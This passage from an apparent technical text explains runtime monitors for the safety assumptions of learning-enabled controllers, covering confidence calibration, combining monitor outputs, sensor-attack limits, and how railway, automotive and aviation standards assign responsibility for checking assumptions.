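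Suppose a detector flags 200 of 10,000 images, and the network is wrong on 20% of the flagged images but only 0.5% of the others. The network then makes 40 errors on flagged images and 49 on the rest. It is 40 times as likely to be wrong on a flagged image, yet the detector misses more than half of the errors, and 160 of its 200 alarms are unnecessary.

### Confidence in each assumption

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tie the monitors to the safety proof. Their method has three steps:

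1. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down which combination of them is sufficient for safety.
2. For each assumption they build a monitor that outputs a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds given the observations so far. They calibrate each monitor with recorded runs.
3. A formula combines the confidences into one figure for the whole guarantee.

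The combination in the first step is often "all of them", but it can also be "at least one", for example if a system has redundant sensors.

A monitor is calibrated if its confidences match the observed frequencies. Among all the moments when it outputs 0.9, the assumption should hold in 90%. With M for the monitor's output and A for the assumption, Ruchkin and colleagues use these two measures:

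expected calibration error = average of |P(A | M) − M|

conservative calibration error = largest value of p − P(A | M = p), over all outputs p

The first measure counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. The second, introduced for safety-critical systems, counts only overconfidence, because a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one. If the second measure is zero or negative, the monitor never overstates the probability.

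Suppose a monitor outputs 0.6 half the time and 0.9 the other half, and the assumption holds in 70% of the 0.6 cases and 80% of the 0.9 cases. The expected error and the conservative error are both 0.10. If the assumption instead held in 97% of the 0.9 cases, the expected error would be 0.085 and the conservative error −0.07, so the monitor would be conservative but still inaccurate.

A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless. If an assumption holds 80% of the time, a monitor that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't change when the assumption fails. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also measure how well a monitor separates safe from unsafe moments, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so it is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for one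 that separates them perfectly.

To calibrate a monitor, they use Platt scaling, which replaces each raw output m by

m′ = 1/(1 + exp(c·log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

A program chooses c and d to fit the recorded runs. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, for example, an overconfident 0.99 becomes 0.91. Engineers can also weight the fit to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence.

If the proof shows that the assumptions are sufficient for safety, a monitor that never overestimates the probability that they hold never overestimates the probability of safety either. For its estimate of safety to be accurate as well as cautious, violations of the assumptions must usually lead to failure. A train with stronger brakes than its proof assumes would often stop safely even when the assumptions don't hold, so low confidence in them would be a poor indicator of actual danger.

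### Combining three confidences

Suppose a car's safety proof needs three assumptions, and calibrated monitors give them confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all three hold is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.838

Even if the assumptions are not independent, the confidences still bound the probability that all three hold. The assumptions fail with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 2%. If no two fail together, at least one fails 17% of the time, so the probability that all three hold is 0.83. If the two rarer failures happen only when the most common one does, that probability is 0.90. Fog could cause such an overlap if it spoils the camera image, wets the road and hides the car ahead.

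The range is narrow because the confidences are high. With three confidences of 0.6, the product is 0.216, but the true value could lie between 0 and 0.6. Having many assumptions also widens the range. With twenty assumptions at a confidence of 0.99 each, the product is about 0.82 and the range runs from 0.80 to 0.99.

Calibration matters more than independence in the first example. If each monitor's reported confidence is 0.05 too high, the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.93. The lower limit then falls from 0.83 to 0.68, a drop far larger than the difference between 0.83 and the product.

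Ruchkin and colleagues compare five ways to combine confidences. Averaging is a poor choice when every assumption has to hold. In the example, the average is 0.943, which is higher than the probability of the least likely assumption and so cannot be the probability that all of them hold. A more cautious rule raises the product to the power of the number of monitors. This gives 0.588, well below the lower limit of 0.83, so it is safe but would trigger many unnecessary alarms.

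For two monitors, the error of the product of their confidences is provably bounded. If both monitors are perfectly calibrated, a product of x means that both assumptions hold with probability at least x², because neither confidence can be below x. The guaranteed probability is therefore 0.81 for a product of 0.9, but only 0.25 for a product of 0.5. The proof requires the assumptions to be independent given the product, and it does not cover three or more monitors.

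### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. The first is the mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a car must reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it must first drive up the opposite slope to gain speed. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps.

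The proof assumes that the starting position and the sensor errors lie in a verified region, and that the car moves as the model predicts for the less steep of two hills. One monitor keeps many possible combinations of starting position and sensor error and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. Its confidence is the share of the weight inside the verified region. The other monitor tests whether the last six observations are consistent with the model. The experiment produced 2,002 runs, with 196,449 moments in total.

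The second system is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline with sonar. It is safe if its distance from the pipe stays between 10 and 50 m for the next 30 seconds. In each run it approaches the pipe and has to turn sharply before it gets too close. A fin gets stuck with a probability of 33%, which limits the turn and violates the model. The first monitor estimates whether the vehicle's position and heading are in the verified region, and the second compares the last four observations with the model. This experiment had 194 runs, with 3,880 moments in total.

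The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety after neutral calibration. For the two errors, lower is better; for separation, higher is better.

| Monitor | Car: expected error | Car: conservative error | Car: separation | Vehicle: expected error | Vehicle: conservative error | Vehicle: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified region only | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
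| Model only | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Squared product | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Every method of combining the two monitors separates safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate have an advantage because they learn from recordings of both monitors together. Multiplying the monitors' outputs requires no joint recordings, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

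A separation of 0.78 or 0.82 means that the product ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order. Its conservative error of 0.18 means that, in some range of outputs, the true frequency of safety is 18 percentage points below the stated confidence. Such a monitor can give an early warning, as Ruchkin and colleagues suggest, but it should not be the only safeguard.

They then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. For the underwater vehicle, the product's conservative error fell from 0.18 to −0.08, but its expected error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. For the mountain car, the conservative error stayed at about 0.18. The model monitor became more cautious on average but more overconfident when its output was at least 0.9, where an operator has least reason to intervene.

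The experiments suit the method because the assumptions were closely related to safety. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. These were severe violations, such as a steeper hill or a stuck fin. With milder violations, more of the alarms would be unnecessary.

### The weakest condition on a network's outputs

A monitor can also check whether the network's output endangers the system, without examining the input. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives such a monitor for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer left, right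 or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35° of its direction.

No tool can verify the network for every possible image. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore leave it out and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it:

1. They divide distances and headings into intervals, and model the controller and the aircraft's motion as transitions between a finite number of states.
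2. They check that this model is safe if every estimate is correct.
3. They let the estimates take any values, however wrong, and mark the transitions that lead to an unsafe state.
4. They work backwards and also mark every state from which no estimate can prevent this.
5. The sequences that avoid the marked states form the condition on the network.

The condition is the weakest that guarantees the modelled system stays safe, so a network that violates it can make the system unsafe.

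Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66° to the right. In the coarsest model, the network can give nine estimates, three of which are acceptable. One of these gets the heading right but wrongly places the aircraft in the middle of the taxiway. The error is harmless because the controller turns left in either case. The other six estimates make the aircraft go straight on or turn right, which is unsafe.

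This full condition refers to the aircraft's true position, which the system does not know during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculate a condition that uses only the estimates. This second condition is generally more restrictive than the first, and for some systems it does not exist. The approach works for TaxiNet because the model has a known starting state and each command has only one possible effect, so the sequence of estimates determines the modelled aircraft's position.

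The resulting monitor has far fewer states than the controller and aircraft together. It has 7 states compared with 99 in the coarsest model, and 301 compared with 92,709 in the finest, which has 303 possible estimates. The calculation for the finest model took about 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and built a probabilistic model of its errors to find out how often the monitor would interrupt the aircraft. They confirmed that the modelled system never becomes unsafe with the monitor in place. However, the probability of an interruption approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, more slowly if the network is more accurate. The same happens with any monitor that has a constant chance of an alarm at each step. If that chance is 1%, the probability of at least one alarm is 63% after 100 steps and more than 99% after 500.

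In this model, every alarm is justified, because the rejected estimate would have led to an unsafe command. But a gust or a slippery patch could push a real aircraft further right than its commands imply, and the monitor would then accept estimates that are safe only for the position it has calculated. An independent position measurement would reveal the error, so the monitor of the network's outputs needs to run alongside a model monitor like ModelPlex's.

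### False alarms and late alarms

A monitor with few errors can still raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 hours of driving contains a violation. The monitor detects 99% of these violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other hours. In 100,000 hours it correctly reports 99 violations and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. If each alarm stops the car, the operator will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

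Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces the number of false alarms. If the monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each reading and the readings are independent, the chance of three false alarms in three readings is one in a million. But a dirty lens affects all three readings, so the real improvement can be much smaller. Waiting also delays the response. With a reading every half second, a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m between the first alarm and the third.

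For some assumptions, even an immediate alarm is too late. If the cruise-control proof assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed, the proof can allow a gap that is too short to avoid a collision when that car brakes, even if a monitor detects the braking at once.

Other violations develop slowly enough for a warning. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor for controllers whose safety argument relies on a certificate, a function that serves as a mathematical proof of the controller's correctness and is often a neural network. At each step, the monitor calculates the set of states the system could reach within a chosen time and checks the certificate for that set. It can therefore start the fallback before the system leaves the certified region. The chosen time must be at least as long as the fallback needs, and the calculated set must include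 every state the system could reach in that time.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict danger from images alone. One version of their method uses a car's recent camera images to forecast the next ones, and a second network estimates from the forecast whether the car will stay on the track. Forecast errors accumulate, so images predicted further ahead look less like the ones the second network learned from. The second network then becomes miscalibrated and raises more false alarms.

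To counter this, Mao and colleagues adjust the second network during operation, without labelling the new images. They report substantially fewer false alarms in tests that included two simulated tasks and small physical racing cars. The adjustment makes the network's answers more decisive, but a decisive answer can still be wrong, so the new calibration needs its own check.

### What the monitor itself assumes

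Every calibration uses recorded or simulated runs and applies only if later operation resembles them. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose properties are not fully known and need a clear signal to abort a manoeuvre in time. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a short time ahead and compares it with simulated states known to be safe or unsafe. Its alarm threshold is set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees error rates without needing a formula for the distribution of the data.

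In a simple version of such a guarantee, engineers simulate 99 manoeuvres that end unsafely, and the monitor gives each a risk score. They set the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the next unsafe manoeuvre comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so there is a 5% chance that it falls below the threshold and the monitor misses the manoeuvre.

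The guarantee holds only if real flights come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If the real aircraft is less stable than any in the simulation, the 5% figure no longer applies, and nothing in the calculation shows this. Feldman and colleagues evaluated their monitor on a simulated flight model, where they controlled the distribution. The evidence from physical vehicles is weaker, because Mao and colleagues used small racing cars, which are very different from passenger cars or aircraft.

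Operators can test for such a change by comparing the monitor's confidences with outcomes. Among 100 independent moments with a confidence of 0.9, the assumption should hold about 90 times, give or take 6. If it holds only 80 times, the monitor almost certainly needs recalibration. Data for this test accumulate slowly because dangerous outcomes are rare. Operators also learn more about missed alarms than false ones, because once an alarm has started the fallback, they can't see what would have happened without it.

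A second monitor could check whether the first is still calibrated, but it would have assumptions of its own. Ruchkin and colleagues leave monitors that check other monitors' assumptions to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a component whose assumptions fail should output "unknown" or a degraded status, so that software that uses its results does not treat a guess as fact. A camera with a covered lens should therefore report that it has no distance estimate, instead of reporting the last or most likely distance.

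### When an attacker controls the inputs

Calibration describes how often a monitor is wrong when nobody interferes with it. An attacker can choose each false reading to fit the situation, so past error rates don't help predict the next error. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) determines when a monitor can still protect the system. In its model, an attacker can set the readings on up to q measurement channels to any values and can also influence the learned controller. The monitor may start the fallback only after the system has left a permitted region, so it cannot keep the system safe by stopping it all the time.

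Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor keeps the system safe against every attack of this size if and only if the channels that remain after removing any 2q of them still determine the quantities that safety depends on.

A water tank with identical level sensors shows why the number doubles. Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10 litres and an attacker controls one sensor. If there are only two sensors, and they read 9.0 and 10.5 litres, the monitor cannot determine which reading is false, so the tank may be safe or overflowing. With a third sensor, the monitor can identify the false reading because the two uncorrupted sensors agree. Protecting against one corrupted sensor therefore takes three sensors, and protecting against two takes five.

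The proof assumes a linear model, measurements without noise, a fallback that starts without delay, and an attacker who uses the same channels throughout. The converse also requires that the learned controller can drive the system into the states that the attack hides. With noise, the condition remains necessary but is no longer sufficient, and the measurements must separate safe from unsafe states by a margin that grows with the noise. An attack based on an inaccurate model of the system is often detectable, but not always.

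If the condition fails, the monitor can still preserve safety by checking every state that fits the readings and starting the fallback if any of them is too close to danger. With readings of 9.0 and 10.5 litres, it would drain the tank. The attacker can then trigger the fallback at will, so the system stays safe but may rarely perform its task.

Authenticating the sensors does not remove the problem, because a device with valid credentials can still send false values or accurately report a condition that its owner created on purpose. Agreement between components is also weak evidence if an attacker can influence all their inputs. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, software agents accurately reported what they inferred from corrupted measurements. Their reports remained consistent while the system left its safe region, so a monitor that compared only their messages detected nothing wrong.

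His results come from theory and simulations of a simplified mobile network, so they do not show how often real attackers could meet these conditions. Designers can still use them before installation to calculate whether the channels that an attacker cannot reach are enough to determine whether the system is safe. If they are, the monitor can tolerate corruption of all the other channels at once. For the tank, one reliable level gauge wired directly to the monitor is enough, but no number of extra sensors on a network the attacker controls would be.

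## Passing the assumptions from the verifier to the operator

The designers of the Cambrian line's signalling relied on the signallers' screen to show when an upload had failed, but nobody passed this assumption on to the programmers who wrote the display software, so they probably did not know about it.

A proof often passes through several organisations: a verifier proves the general theorem, a supplier builds the product, a project team configures it for one line, and an operator runs and maintains it. The verifier knows that the braking proof assumes a deceleration of at least 1.0 m/s², but a mechanic who fits a different brake pad ten years later has probably never heard of the proof. For the proof to keep applying to the train, someone has to write the assumption down, assign it to a person who can check it, and get that person's confirmation. If nobody assigns it, the supplier may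 expect the operator to check the brakes while the operator believes the supplier already has.

### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues, whose formula links a proof about a model to the real system, surveyed how researchers state their assumptions. They chose 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, of which 43 concern verification, 36 control, and 25 runtime assurance, the field that includes monitors and fallbacks. The papers contained 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. The survey had three steps:

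1. They extracted each guarantee, the assumptions behind it, and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as the word "assume".
2. They labelled the extracts, using 14 labels for assumptions and nine for guarantees. They also tried to write each assumption as a formula and noted which of 21 language features it needed, such as probabilities or time limits.
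3. They sorted the 14 assumption labels into four categories and counted which assumptions occur with which guarantees.

One assumption can have several labels, so the 423 assumptions have 637 labels in total:

| Category | Share of labels | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The form of the model, its accuracy, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, outside tools such as simulators |
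| Physical | 18.7% | Laws of motion, actuator limits, starting state, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Measurement errors, delays, reliability of learned detectors |

Safety is the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Assumptions about perception make up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees of performance or feasibility, even though a missed obstacle can cause a collision. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers assume good sensing without saying so. They cite an exception, a proof by Yang and Ozay that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An operator can check this condition by counting missing readings.

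The two labels for neural networks make up only about 4% of the total. Most papers with a learned component treat it as an ordinary mathematical function and state nothing specific to the network. The percentage alone does not prove that researchers omit something, because papers without a neural network have no reason to state assumptions about one.

Many safety guarantees also hold only from certain starting states, which makes them harder to reuse elsewhere. Fixed bounds often hide uncertainty. If a paper assumes a distance error of at most 0.5 m, for example, the reader may not be able to tell whether all measurements meet that limit or only 99% of them do.

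Li and colleagues make four recommendations to researchers:

- State whether the guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, describe the shape and size of the permitted set, and how the result changes with its size.
- State the conditions on sensing and perception, such as limits on noise, missing readings and delay, and show how the result changes when these conditions are tightened or relaxed.
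- Report measurable properties of any neural network, such as its calibration error, the limits of its operating domain, and how strongly its output can react to a small change in its input.
- Name each source of randomness and the accepted risk.

For the fourth, they propose a common form:

Pr_D[Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

D is the random process that produced the data, Ω is the chance variation between runs, α is the accepted share of runs in which the guarantee fails, and δ is the accepted risk that the data were misleading. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula means that in at least 95% of repeated data collections, the guarantee would hold in at least 99% of runs. Three hundred independent brake tests without a violation support such a claim if engineers fixed the bounds before testing.

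The survey's labelling was manual, and its broadest label, for the form of the model, may include assumptions about sensors or networks. Two people independently labelled only a 10–20% sample. The selection favoured papers with explicit guarantees and left out research on security, real-time scheduling and human interaction, which partly explains why guarantees about timing and security are rare. The counts describe only published papers, which may omit assumptions because of page limits, and a supplier's internal documents may be more complete. The survey gives good reason to ask a verifier about sensors and networks, but it does not measure how often deployed systems lack this information.

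### Railways: three levels of safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, covers generic systems and specific applications. A generic product might be an interlocking computer that many railways can use, and a generic application might combine that computer with one country's signalling rules. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical reference work, defines a specific application as a generic application whose parameters engineers have set and that only one installation can use.

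The supplier states the assumptions as application conditions in the generic safety case. A condition might limit the temperature in the equipment room or require staff to verify temporary speed limits after a restart. The team responsible for a station then shows in the specific safety case how the installation meets each condition. If a condition depends on later behaviour, the team has to pass it to the operator as an operating or maintenance rule.

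Most of the work is confirming that the conditions are met. If a product has 60 conditions and a railway installs it at 40 stations, the supplier writes the conditions once, but the project teams have to account for all 60 at each station, or 2,400 in total.

According to BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British edition of EN 50129, mutual acceptance by national railways is meant for generic products and applications, not for a specific application such as the installation at a particular station. Similarly, under a template from the CRR, Ireland's rail regulator, only a safety case for the specific project can support an authorisation, although it may draw on generic safety cases.

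The standard mostly lets each project decide who does the work, as long as the roles remain independent. The project therefore has to name the people who will confirm the conditions. The standard also covers operation, maintenance and modification after acceptance, so a change to the equipment or its use may require re-examining the safety argument.

CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, approved a new edition on 20 April 2026. Its members must adopt it by 31 May 2027 and withdraw conflicting national standards by 31 May 2029. The main changes concern safety tests, software tools and cybersecurity. BSI notes that after a system is partially modified, its new parts may comply with the current edition and its old parts with the previous one. The safety case must then show which edition applies to each part.

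### Road vehicles: a component without a vehicle

A company that makes a sensor or a piece of control software often does not know which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, allows the company to develop the component as a "safety element out of context". The company assumes the requirements and surroundings that a vehicle manufacturer would normally specify.

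In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues apply the idea to software that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position. They develop the software once and reuse it in two machines. They distinguish assumptions that every machine must satisfy, such as the permitted range of a setting, from assumptions that matter only for a particular guarantee. For instance, the accuracy of the positioning may depend on a machine's physical properties. A machine that violates an assumption needed only for the accuracy guarantee loses that guarantee but may still be able to use the software safely.

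The integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, has to confirm the assumptions. The chip manufacturer Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* states that the system integrator must verify and fulfil all "assumptions of use". Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* also recommends that the developer supply tests which show that the software behaves the same after integration as it did during development. The integrator still has to check the assumptions if the software passes these tests, because the same behaviour can be unsuitable for the vehicle.

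Šljivo and colleagues attach the test results to the guarantee they support and record the test conditions as assumptions. An integrator can then see that a measured response time applies only to a certain processor and compiler setting. If the vehicle does not match those assumptions, the integrator can modify or replace the component, or adapt the vehicle, for example by converting a signal to the expected format.

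How much engineers recheck depends on what changed. If they add an assumption about timing, they reassess the guarantees about timing. If they change an existing assumption or guarantee, or the design of the component or the system, they revisit all of the component's assumptions and guarantees.

Passing assumptions to the operator is less reliable for cars than for railways, because a car's operator is usually a private driver. A railway can require trained staff to measure the brakes, but a car manufacturer cannot expect a driver to check a processor's timing. The manufacturer therefore has to confirm such assumptions before sale, monitor them automatically, or include them in workshop inspections.

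The published guidelines on safety elements out of context date from 2018 and are in Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles* standard. Part 10 is informative only, so the other parts take precedence if they conflict with it. A revision is under way, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026) lists 14 October 2026 as the start of a 12-week ballot on the draft.

### Aviation: the domain of a learned component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation. In the guidance, the operational domain is the set of conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain is the set for its learned component. The guidance's worked examples include a visual landing aid and an automatic taxiing system.

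The company applying for approval states the domain. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the company might specify daylight, visibility of at least 5 km and a height below 300 m. The company's evidence has to cover the whole domain, so tests at noon in clear weather would not be enough for a domain that also includes dusk and haze.

The guidance also includes objectives for monitoring the domain in operation. A monitor can compare the aircraft's height and the reported visibility with the domain's limits, and engineers can generate the monitor from a formal description of the domain. The network may still be wrong inside the limits. Retraining the network requires new evidence, and extending its use to night flights requires both new evidence and a new domain.

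EASA's guidance leaves developers much to work out. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, reports finding no further guidance on either domain, so it proposes a method for defining both.

The guidance is not binding. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, and says it also responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

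EASA's June 2026 draft of the next issue of its guidance adds reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers by trial and error. EASA says the draft also covers "Level 3" systems, its category for advanced automation. In some of these operations, the human user may be elsewhere or absent. If nobody is there to respond to the alarm, the monitor has to start the fallback itself.

The three arrangements divide the work as follows:

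| | Railway signalling | Road vehicles | Machine learning in aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the assumption | Supplier of the generic product or application | Developer of the component | Company applying for approval |
| Who checks it | Project team, with independent assessment; then the operator | Integrator | Applicant before approval; a monitor in operation |
| Evidence | Specific safety case that answers each condition | Comparison with the vehicle, test results and their conditions | Definition of the domain, tests across it, monitoring records |
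| What reopens the check | Modified equipment or use | Changed component, vehicle design or assumption | Retraining or a wider domain |
| Status in October 2026 | New edition published; old one valid until 2029 | 2018 edition in force; revision in draft | Guidance only; binding rules proposed |

### A record for the braking assumption

None of these arrangements helps if the assumption itself is vague. "The brakes are in good condition" gives a mechanic nothing to measure. The following record is an invented example for one train, with the braking figures used earlier:

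| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | From any speed up to 30 m/s, full emergency braking on level track gives at least the deceleration b used by the controller, on dry and wet rails |
| Bound | b = 1.00 m/s² |
| Evidence | Brake test and calculation of the correction factors: 1.08 m/s², with a possible error of 0.02 m/s²; the report states the date, pad type and brake software version |
| Owner | The operator's brake engineer, who signs the result; an independent assessor reviews it |
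| Check interval | Every six months; also before the train returns to service after a change of pads, brake parts or brake software, and whenever the infrastructure manager changes the allowance for wet rails |
| Action on violation | Withdraw the train until it is repaired, or until engineers have approved a lower b for the train and the trackside equipment |

The record includes the allowance for wet rails because the infrastructure manager, not the operator, sets it. A stricter allowance can lower the guaranteed deceleration below 1.00 m/s² even if the train is unchanged. The infrastructure manager therefore needs its own record of the allowance, with a duty to inform every operator before changing it.

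If the braking assumption is violated, the operator must update the trackside computer as well as the train's. Suppose the next test gives only 0.98 m/s². After subtracting 0.02 for the test error and 0.06 for six months of wear, the operator can rely on 0.90 m/s². Entering this value in the train's computer makes the train brake earlier, but the trackside computer also uses b when it changes a movement authority. To lower the permitted speed from 30 to 20 m/s, it must now move the point at least 278 m further on, instead of 250 m. If only the train receives the new value, the trackside computer can still issue an authority that the train cannot obey.

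If the controller is a neural network, a lower b also requires a new verification, because engineers checked the network's actions only with b = 1.00 m/s². The record for a learned controller therefore has to identify the exact version of the network and the value of b used in its check. Until the check succeeds with the new value, the operator has to keep the train out of service or run it with a controller already proved safe at 0.90 m/s².
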